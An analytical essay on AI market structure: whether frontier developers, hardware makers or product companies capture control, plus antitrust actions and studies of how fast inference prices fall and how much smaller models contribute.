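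But a government can't regulate well if it doesn't know what a developer has built. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's access was more limited, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still can't check the conclusions for themselves.

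### Whether a lead matters if few customers need it

The main reply to the concentration view is the spread view's premise that most tasks do not need the best model, so being ahead gives a developer little power. Pilz and colleagues accept that this is true in some fields. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, the performance effect gives the leader almost nothing, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer. Eventually everyone has a program that is good enough for the task. If summarising contracts or answering customers' questions has a similar ceiling, having the best model won't give a developer much control over those uses.

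Those who expect concentration reply that this ceiling doesn't exist for someone whose competitor may have a better model. Pilz and colleagues cite automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take the whole profit, and lawyers on opposite sides of a case. If both sides can rent the same model, neither gains an edge, but either would be at a disadvantage without it. The developer then has power over both, since it decides what they pay and who gets access first. Vipra and Korinek report that OpenAI gave a few partners access to GPT-4 before its release, including the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested.

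A developer may also need the best model more than its customers do. If the model speeds up the developer's own research, a lead is useful even when no customer would pay extra for it. This makes the feedback argument central to the concentration view. Without that feedback, leading developers depend on customers wanting something better than last year's model, and that demand could disappear in one field after another as models reach the ceiling.

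Leading developers might even keep their customers after losing their technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, where switching costs may keep people from leaving even if a rival's model is just as good. Google would then keep its power because it owns the search engine and office software, not because it has the best model.

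## The case that control moves to chips, data centres and products

The shift view extends the point about Google's search engine and office software to the whole industry. People in the industry describe it as a "stack", with chips at the bottom, then data centres, then models, and the products customers use at the top. Narayanan and Kapur make the most careful case that control will end up at the product level, and they expect OpenAI and Anthropic to move into products themselves to avoid a price war.

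### Why inference might sell at cost

Narayanan and Kapur list five conditions that push the price of a token towards its marginal cost, as in Bertrand's argument. They describe a later, settled market in which expensive training runs no longer produce much better models.

For control to move this way, the sellers' models have to be much alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly, and buyers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. For a growing share of jobs, an open-weight model is good enough. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, disagree about the top of the market. They wrote in May that open-weight models were noticeably worse at real office work, regardless of benchmark scores, and put very little pressure on the price of Anthropic's Opus. Anthropic was also selling a faster version of Opus at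 six times the regular price. Their firm's spending on Claude had reached a rate of almost $11 million a year, so at least some heavy buyers do not treat the models as alike.

In Bertrand's market, a company with lower costs than its rivals still makes a profit, so competition eliminates profits only if rivals also have similar costs. Narayanan and Kapur argue that ideas spread so quickly that developers spend about the same to train a model of a given quality, and that inference costs differ even less. But Nishball and colleagues report that better software alone raised the output of one Nvidia chip from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000, running the same open-weight model. Inference costs can therefore differ a great deal for as long as some companies have better engineers or newer chips.

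It is easier to accept that there are no local monopolies. A railway could charge high prices where it owned the only line, but a data centre can sell tokens to customers almost anywhere, unless a government intervenes, as the United States did with Fable 5 and Mythos. A shortage of capacity is a bigger obstacle. If North and South, the two hosting companies in the earlier example, could each produce only 500 million tokens a day, North would gain nothing by undercutting South, because it would already be selling everything it could make. Nishball and colleagues expect a shortage of chips to keep developers in this position for the foreseeable future. Narayanan and Kapur think investment and better algorithms will end the shortage.

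The case also requires that sellers not collude to stop prices from falling. Railways and utilities sometimes agreed to keep prices high, but Narayanan and Kapur doubt that model developers could, because customers would switch to models just behind the frontier. Silicon Continent describes open-weight models as a ceiling on frontier prices. In its example, though, a million output tokens cost $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model, and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. A ceiling that allows a price almost 22 times as high leaves three large sellers plenty of room to raise prices in parallel, even without an agreement.

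Finally, switching suppliers must be easy. For plain inference it mostly is, because programmers can use routing software that works with any supplier. Narayanan and Kapur predict that developers will try to make it harder.

The five conditions fit the market for year-old abilities better than the frontier in 2026. At the frontier, the forecast depends on the chip shortage ending and progress slowing, and Narayanan and Kapur do not say when they expect either.

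### Six earlier industries

Narayanan and Kapur support the theory with the history of six industries that built expensive infrastructure: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the builders earned thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the benefit went to the infrastructure's users. American railways returned an estimated 15 percent a year up to 1860, counting indirect benefits, but capacity later caught up with demand and many of the companies failed. In the late 1990s, the capacity of telecoms networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit, which often doesn't cover their cost of capital.

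Cloud computing companies escaped pressure to cut prices by making it expensive for customers to leave. Customers build on services that only one provider offers, commit in advance to spending a certain amount, and pay "egress fees" to move their data out. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, escaped that pressure because it has almost no competitor in making the most advanced chips.

Narayanan and Kapur think no model developer is likely to get a monopoly like TSMC's, so developers will have to imitate cloud and business software companies. Software companies have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. An extra copy of a program costs nothing, customers find it hard to leave, and a finished program can earn money for many years. Tokens do cost money to produce, and a frontier model is soon out of date, so the only one of these advantages that model developers can readily build is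 making it hard for customers to leave.

Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator at Princeton, reads the same history differently in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, arguing that railway owners could not capture the farmers' gains for three reasons. Regulators eventually made the owners charge reasonable rates, based on weight and distance. The owners also could not see which farms were making money, and they were badly placed to take up farming themselves. Electricity companies faced similar limits.

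Regulation explains electricity's thin margins better than Bertrand competition does, because a utility with a local monopoly has no rival to undercut it. The telecoms crash fits Narayanan and Kapur's account better, since prices fell when capacity outran demand. But if regulation kept railways and utilities from making large profits, their history gives little reason to expect thin margins in AI, where no regulator caps the price of a token.

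### Whether volume could repay the investment

Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers couldn't sell enough tokens to make up for thin margins. They start from an estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and calculate the annual revenue needed to repay it over five years at a net margin of 5 percent. Repaying $4 trillion would take $800 billion in profit a year, which requires $16 trillion in revenue. Repaying $8 trillion would require $32 trillion in revenue a year, about a quarter of the world's GDP.

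The calculation multiplies correctly but counts the investment twice. A net margin is what remains after all costs, including depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of equipment over its life. A company that makes 5 percent after depreciation is already recovering its investment, and the 5 percent is additional. If depreciation takes 50 percent of revenue, and electricity, staff and everything else take 45 percent, a depreciation charge of $800 billion requires revenue of $1.6 trillion. The higher estimate requires $3.2 trillion, and both amounts are a tenth of the published figures.

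Revenue of $1.6 trillion would still be 36 times Anthropic's, which Nishball and colleagues put at a yearly rate of about $44 billion in May 2026. At a 5 percent margin, it would produce $80 billion in profit, a return of only 2 percent a year on $4 trillion. So investors do need better margins, even though the claim about a quarter of world GDP is wrong.

The five-year equipment life assumed in the example may also be too long. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips wear out or become obsolete in one to three years, while companies' accounts spread the cost over five or six. If all the equipment lasted three years, the revenue needed in the example would rise to between $2.7 trillion and $5.3 trillion. But buildings and power lines last much longer than that, and the chips may too. Nishball and colleagues report that the rent for Nvidia's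 H100, a 2022 design, rose 40 percent between October 2025 and May 2026. Customers therefore still value the chip, though rents could fall again once the shortage ends.

### How developers can tie customers in

Most of OpenAI's revenue has long come from ChatGPT rather than from selling tokens to programmers. Narayanan and Kapur see such products as the way for developers to keep customers, because a product may be much harder to replace than a model, which a customer could replace in an afternoon.

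One reason control might move to products is that they store data that makes switching harder. A company that has used the same assistant for two years has built up a history of conversations, an index of its documents and a set of custom routines. A rival's model may be just as good, but it starts with none of this. OpenAI's Company Knowledge and Anthropic's Claude Cowork already work this way. It is less clear how much this keeps customers from leaving, since the most valuable records are usually in older systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP, and open standards might let customers transfer the rest.

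The extreme version is the "digital worker", an AI agent that joins a company's teams and learns what nobody has written down. Anthropic launched an early product of this kind, Claude Tag, in June 2026. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a company might be unable to get rid of such a worker, but they call the idea speculative and expect businesses to resist it because of that risk.

Ecosystems have not kept customers tied to AI developers so far. Windows became more valuable as more people wrote programs for it, and OpenAI hoped for something similar from its GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, but the store was unsuccessful. Anthropic's plugins offer too little to keep anyone from leaving. Developers could also train on their customers' data, so that each customer made the product better for the next, but Silicon Continent notes that corporate agreements usually forbid this. Narayanan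 and Kapur reply that one willing customer in each sector would be enough to start the process, though this is still conjecture.

AI developers already use contracts and bundling to keep customers. They sign customers up for several years or sell them credits in advance. These contracts may not hold customers for long, because large buyers insist on the right to leave and antitrust regulators can easily spot written lock-in. Bundling is stronger because when Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software, or Google includes Gemini, the AI seems to cost the customer nothing extra, and a separate seller can hardly beat that price. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such software of their own, but they can team up with a company that does. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that Salesforce has made Claude the default model in its customer database and in Slack.

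Habits and skills also keep people using a product. Someone who works with one AI tool every day gets better at using it and may get worse at doing the work unaided. Users can also become emotionally attached to a model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur add, more speculatively, that buyers often can't judge the quality of writing or advice even after receiving it, so they may stay with a provider they trust, as they do with lawyers.

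Charging by outcome lets a company profit from customers who are already tied in. Suppose an AI agent settles a complaint with 20 cents' worth of tokens and saves $6 of staff time. A company that sells tokens in a competitive market earns little more than 20 cents. If it charged per settled complaint, it might ask for $3. But rivals could offer the same service for $2 or $1, so the higher price lasts only if something else stops the customer from leaving. The buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as a settled complaint. A seller paid per complaint has a reason to close complaints without solving them, and a buyer has a reason to pack several into one. Narayanan and Kapur think outcome pricing is unlikely in the short term.

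### Hardware, alliances and capital

Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, who wrote the Silicon Continent article, expect profits to go to hardware makers and to the organisations that put models to work, because model developers have customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who face almost no competition. Their example of an organisation putting models to work is a tax authority that wants to catch fraud. Existing models can search its files for anomalies, but officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model does little to speed that up. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. If the bottleneck is organisation, most of the gains go to whoever reorganises, using whatever model is available. This view is much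 closer to the spread view than anything Narayanan and Kapur predict.

One problem for the hardware half of the argument is that profits from the boom were going to the model developers. By May 2026, TSMC and Nvidia had hardly raised their prices, while Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent within the year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the hardware makers are holding prices down to build a bigger market, whereas Nishball and colleagues think TSMC is making a mistake. Either way, TSMC and Nvidia are rationing something every developer needs, which gives them power over developers that their prices don't reflect.

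Kshirsagar expects control to go to alliances between cloud companies and model developers, mainly Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, while Google is both a cloud company and a developer. The three limits on railways don't apply to these companies. They can charge what they like for tokens, they can see from usage which of their customers' applications are succeeding, and they already sell competing software.

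Kshirsagar and Chen describe how this could lead to lock-in. Spreading the cost of $40 billion of equipment over six years gives a yearly charge of $6.7 billion, while spreading it over three years gives $13.3 billion. If the equipment really lasts only three years, Microsoft's accounts understate its yearly costs by $6.6 billion. That attracts investors and lets Microsoft offer OpenAI cheap compute, which OpenAI can pass on in low prices. Customers build their systems around the cheap product, and by the time the real costs show, switching would take months of engineering. Kshirsagar and Chen point out that people stayed with Google's search engine even though its rivals were only a click away.

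The argument depends on investors taking the accounts at face value. It also relies on a forecast that proved wrong. In October 2025, Kshirsagar and Chen thought that models were levelling off, but AI agents improved sharply within months, and METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Customers have more reason to accept the cost of switching when a rival's next model may be much better. The alliances are also looser than the argument suggests, since by October 2025 OpenAI had signed contracts worth $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, a separate cloud company.

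In May 2025 the analyst Benedict Evans argued that models were already commodities and that money was the only barrier to building one (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). DeepSeek had built one with about $1.6 billion. Evans thought developers had hardly any real products, "just text boxes" and connections for other people's software. That is out of date now that Anthropic sells Claude Code, a popular programming agent. His point about money holds up better, but it lends some support to the concentration view. A barrier of billions of dollars keeps out universities and most countries, though any sufficiently rich newcomer can still enter.

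### When the supplier is also a competitor

Anthropic sells inference to companies that make programming tools, and Claude Code competes with those tools. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that a developer in this position could harm its rivals without changing its published prices. It could answer their requests more slowly, or keep new features for its own product. If a model chooses services on a user's behalf, the developer could steer it towards the developer's own.

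Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can be profitable. Suppose a developer makes a monthly profit of $5 on the inference it sells for each user of a rival's tool, and $15 on each user of its own. Slower answers drive away 10,000 of the rival's users, and half of them move to the developer's tool. The developer loses $50,000 a month on inference sales and gains $75,000 from its new users. It would not want to destroy the rival, because it still earns money from the users who stay.

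Besanson and Celani propose a test that outsiders could run to compare the service a developer gives its own products with the service it gives similar customers in the same region. The test would flag any gap of more than about 15 percent in the slowest responses that lasts a week without a documented reason. A developer's own product may be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same building as the model. A developer that failed the test, and that others depended on, would have to offer rivals the same quality and terms and keep records of how its models choose between services. Besanson and Celani present no measurements showing that any developer discriminates in this way, so their essay is a warning about what could happen.

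OpenAI has openly refused to supply a product owned by a rival. On 28 August 2026, it told SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It set 12 November as the shutoff date and withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor.

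Losing OpenAI's models probably did Cursor little damage. Cursor said they handled only about 5 percent of its traffic (The Business Index, *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage*, 2026), and Tunguz reports that Anthropic increased Cursor's allowance of Claude the same day. Cutting off a customer has little effect when another supplier will provide models of similar quality. A start-up that had built everything around one model would have been in more trouble. European law would not have helped it, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave, not customers whose provider drops them (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

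### What competition authorities have examined

Narayanan and Kapur complain that competition authorities look mainly at the bottom of the stack. American cases fit that description. Arm licenses processor designs to much of the industry and now sells data-centre chips itself. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting its position as a licensor now that it competes in chips, according to Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*. The Department of Justice is asking about Nvidia's nearly $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a major site for distributing open-weight models.

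The Hugging Face deal also matters for the spread view. Ten civil-society groups warned that users of open-weight models could end up depending on a chipmaker instead of a closed developer. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' hardware. The deal could easily have fallen outside European merger rules, which normally apply only when at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million. Bologa puts Hugging Face's entire revenue at $150 million.

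Other authorities have started to look at products. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published a study of AI agents, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market. The authority concluded that starting an agent business is easier than training a model, but that new companies struggle to reach users and get data. It recommended that users be able to move between agents, though BTW Media notes that the recommendations are not binding.

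The European Commission went further and ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) describes a price of zero as unprecedented in an order of this kind. Turkey's authority has opened a formal investigation into Google's AI features, according to *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (Antitrust Intelligence, 2026). None of these formal cases concerns whether a developer gives its own products better inference than it sells to their competitors.

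## How fast a given ability gets cheaper, and what smaller models contribute

The spread, concentration and shift views all assume that a given level of ability gets cheaper to run each year. Published estimates of the annual fall in price range from about 40 percent to 900-fold, mostly because researchers measured different prices over different periods.

### Three ways to measure the price

The price per token is what a seller lists for one model. The price per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to finish the task. The price for a fixed score is the lowest price at which any model achieves a given score on a test.

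Suppose last year's best model got 70 of 100 science questions right, cost $10 per million tokens and used a million tokens on the test. Its price is the same this year, but a new, smaller model also gets 70 right and costs $1 per million tokens. The smaller model reasons at length, so it uses three million tokens on the test. The lowest price per token for a score of 70 has fallen tenfold, while the cost of getting that score has fallen from $10 to $3.

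Sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, and found that only about one closed model in twenty changed its price in a typical month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the posted price of the same model on the same service fell about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the fall in prices comes from new models, so customers benefit only if they switch. A business that has built its systems around one closed model and can't easily switch keeps paying roughly the same price.

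### Epoch's range of 9 to 900

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how fast a given ability gets cheaper in 2025. It took former record scores on six benchmarks, or standard tests. For each score, it listed the models that had each been the cheapest so far to reach it, and fitted a trend to their prices per token. These prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50.

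One of these scores was GPT-4's on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, matching that score cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat it for 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted trend is a 40-fold fall in price per year.

The fastest trend is for GPT-4o's score on the same questions, and it rests on four models released within seven months. The lowest price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Extending that trend to a full year gives the figure of 900. The slowest trends, at around ninefold a year, are for things GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do in 2023. Epoch also found that prices fell faster after January 2024, with the median rising from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, but cautioned that the fastest falls might not last.

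Epoch excluded reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. That was sensible in early 2025, but the exclusion now covers most of the models people use for hard work.

### A slower fall for whole tests

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025 and revised the following March, avoided this problem by pricing whole tests. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always taking the cheapest host for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a test. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. Their main estimate comes from an equation of this form:

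log(cost of the test) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time

The score is on a stretched scale, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. *c* is the rate at which cost changes among models with the same score. Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the others.

The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on a software repair test. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90 percent interval for science runs from 2.4 to 11.5. The software estimate rests on only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

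They then estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms, since prices also fall when sellers accept smaller margins or chips improve. To remove the effect of margins, they repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold for science and 4.7-fold for mathematics. Chips of a given performance get about 30 percent cheaper each year, so hardware alone would reduce a cost of $1 to 70 cents. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.7 gives 3.2, which is how they estimated that algorithms make inference about three times cheaper each year.

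"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and margins, including distillation, mixture of experts and better training data. Price is also an unreliable guide to cost, because hosts of the same open-weight model charge very different prices, as He and colleagues found. Using the cheapest host's price helps, but that host may have quantised the model most heavily, making it slightly worse. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the science result dropped to 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no change. The threefold figure applies to the best open-weight models at each price, not to open-weight models in general.

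### Why the 2026 estimates disagree

Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found that the price per token for a constant level of ability fell by about 40 percent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. The whole fall came in 2025, mostly in a few months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

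Zhu's estimate averages over every model on sale, including many that a buyer seeking the lowest price would never choose, which explains part of the gap with Gundlach and colleagues. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price fell by only 37 percent a year for a moderate level and 57 percent for a higher one. Timing may explain some of the rest. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates a break in prices to May 2024, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's ability from $30 to $5 per million input tokens and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. The studies that found the fastest falls include this price war, whereas Zhu's rates above start after it, in January 2025. But Zhu's estimates going back to February 2024, though very uncertain, show no faster fall, which counts against timing as the main explanation.

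If a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, it appears more able than it is, and ability appears to get cheaper faster than it does. Zhu found signs of this in six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but the estimated price fall shrank to about 29 percent a year, and its uncertainty interval then included zero. The other studies use some of the same benchmarks, so they may overstate the fall too.

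Two more estimates are higher than Zhu's. Zhang and colleagues put the fall on OpenRouter at about 70 percent a year after adjusting for quality. In September 2026, Epoch AI put it at 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that figure is for the cost of completing tasks since 2023, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own task data do not establish any fall, but they include only 14 of the 87 models that matter most in Epoch's analysis, and Zhu accepts that they can't test Epoch's result.

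| Study | What it priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | 2024 to 2026 | About 3-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |
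| Epoch AI, 2026 | Completed tasks | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |

There is good evidence that the price of a given ability fell severalfold per year in 2024 and 2025 for buyers willing to switch to whichever model was cheapest. The evidence for 2026 is more mixed, and it would be unwise to rely on a 900-fold fall continuing.

### Why flagship prices do not follow

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* sorts models by price per million input tokens into economy (under 50 cents), mid-tier (up to $5), and flagship (above $5). Economy prices halved every 1.1 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years. Flagship prices follow no such pattern, since a curve of steady decline explains only 3 percent of their variation.

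One reason is that each new flagship can do more than the last, and sellers charge for the improvement. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens because it could reason at length and few rivals could. The premium shrank a few months later, when DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same, at 55 cents.

The result also follows partly from the definition. No model priced below $5 counts as a flagship, so the flagship price can never fall below $5, however cheap the ability becomes. The price of GPT-4's ability fell from $30 in March 2023 to $5 with GPT-4o and then to $2 with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The study uses that sequence as an example of mid-tier prices, although it lists GPT-4 as a flagship. Its finding usefully describes what people pay for the newest ability, but it is not evidence that old abilities stay expensive.

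### Reading the weights

The main reason a small model is cheaper to run is that a chip has less to read. A model normally produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the active weights from memory, does a small amount of arithmetic with them, and starts again for the next token. The arithmetic is so fast that a chip serving one person spends most of its time waiting for memory. This puts a limit on speed:

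tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from memory in a second. Suppose a graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second and runs a model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the card must read 54 gigabytes per token, so it can't produce more than about 18 tokens a second. At 4 bits, it reads 13.5 gigabytes per token, which raises the limit to about 74 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, partly because the card also reads its stored record of the conversation.

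A data centre avoids much of this problem by serving many people at once. The chip can read a set of weights once and use them for a hundred conversations before moving to the next set, so each conversation accounts for only a hundredth of the reading. With enough conversations, arithmetic becomes the limit instead, but the amount of arithmetic also grows with the number of active parameters. Someone running a model at home usually has only one conversation, so the chip does all of the reading for that conversation alone.

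In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided improvements in inference into those that need fewer active parameters for the same quality and those that make each parameter cheaper to use. Speculative sampling is of the second kind. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all while reading its weights only once. If most of the draft is right, the large model produces several tokens for little more than it costs to produce one.

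### Quantisation and its limit

Quantisation also makes a model cheaper to run by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts both the memory the model takes up and the bytes read per token to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy.

But a developer can make that saving only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, points out that quantisation can't go below one bit and that a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Someone who starts with carelessly written software might make it many times more efficient in a year or two, but couldn't keep repeating that gain. If inference keeps getting three times cheaper every year, most of the improvement has to come from somewhere else.

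### Mixture of experts helps data centres most

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which takes about 18 times less computation than using them all. At 4 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 18.5 gigabytes per token instead of 335.

Each token uses only some of the model's experts, but the next token may need different ones, so all 335 gigabytes of weights have to be somewhere the chip can reach quickly. A company with racks of connected chips can spread the weights across them and keep every expert busy with requests from different customers. A low number of active parameters doesn't help a person with one graphics card if the model won't fit on it.

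Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. A 27-billion-parameter model at the same precision needs 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one card. Both are free to download, but nearly everyone who wants to use Kimi K3 has to rent it from a host.

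Gundlach and colleagues found that mixtures of experts offered the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high levels of accuracy. Ordinary "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, were better value only at the lowest levels. The mixtures of experts were often newer and had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Still, it suggests that developers prefer, for their most capable models, the design that suits home users least.

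Some small mixture-of-experts models fit on home computers. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, which take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and it runs very fast because it activates only 3 billion of them at a time. It is a capable small model, but it doesn't help anyone run a trillion-parameter model on a desktop computer.

### Getting more out of a small model

Distillation improves a small model by training it on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of about 32 billion parameters on answers from its R1 model, including the reasoning. The resulting model scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, according to a table by Epoch AI, while Qwen's own version of the same size had scored 47 percent a few months earlier. Memory needs and speed per token stayed the same, but the new model used more tokens because part of the improvement came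 from learning to reason at length.

Longer training can improve a small model without a stronger model to imitate. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer could use the same compute to train 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens or 5 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion. The larger model will usually be somewhat better, because any training budget has a best balance between size and data, and the smaller model is trained on far more data than that balance requires. But the smaller model costs a quarter as much to run. If it is used enough, the developer saves money overall by choosing it, even after spending extra on training to make up the lost quality.

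Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that developers of these models have increased training data per active parameter 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as researchers had recommended in 2022. Some of that growth may come from mixtures of experts, which have fewer active parameters but don't need less data.

It is hard to say exactly how much of the price fall comes from smaller models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main explanation for the threefold yearly gain, because each generation of large models is a better teacher for the next generation of small ones. The argument relies mostly on ruling out other explanations and doesn't measure distillation directly. But it fits another result from Gundlach and colleagues, that the cost of the highest science scores fell about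 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest only 1.7-fold. They suggest that distillation and mixture of experts may explain the difference. Recent, difficult abilities usually appear first in very large models and can move to much smaller ones, whereas the models with easy abilities were already small.

If distillation explains most of the fall, cheap models depend on expensive ones. Small models would improve more slowly if developers stopped training larger ones, and they could fall further behind if leading developers stopped others from imitating their models.

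### What runs on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and sold for under $2,500 at the time.

Epoch first estimated how large a model each card could hold. On the previous card, with 24 gigabytes of memory, it set aside about 6.6 gigabytes for the stored record of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 for other software. That left room for about 27 billion parameters at slightly over half a byte each. On the RTX 5090, the limit was about 40 billion. But a reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, which increases the stored record to about 15 gigabytes and, by the same calculation, lowers the RTX 5090's limit to around 25 billion parameters. A home user therefore has to choose between a larger model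 and one that leaves more memory for reasoning.

The lag was about seven months on tests of science and general knowledge, but a little over twelve on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* supports this warning, finding that open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

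Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models up to the end of October 2026 contains no repeat of this measurement. Less formal evidence suggests that small models have kept up. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal web page, compares two Qwen models on the same computer. The 2024 model has 72 billion parameters and scored 49 percent on GPQA Diamond. The April 2026 model has 27 billion parameters, takes up 14 gigabytes at 4 bits and scored 88 percent. The highest score in Epoch's 2025 table was 87 percent, by xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. On this one test, a model that fits on a gaming card matched the frontier about nine months later, well within Epoch's range. However, this is the kind of public test that Epoch warned about.

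Models that run on laptops have improved similarly. *The Hardware Stood Still* reports a comparison by Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2024 and still had 128 two years later. Over that time, the score of the best open model that fitted on it rose from 10 to 47 on one industry index. Since the memory did not change, almost all of the gain came from better models. However, most people own much less powerful laptops.

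Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, nearly 19 times what fits on the card. That ratio overstates the improvement needed, because a mixture of experts is weaker than a dense model of the same total size, and GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion parameters per token. The forecast still requires small models to keep improving about as fast as they have so far, and GLM-5.2 will be an old model by then.

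### Why a task can cost more as tokens get cheaper

Epoch AI found that the average number of tokens in reasoning models' output was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. If the price per token falls to a third while the output grows fivefold, an answer costs two-thirds more.

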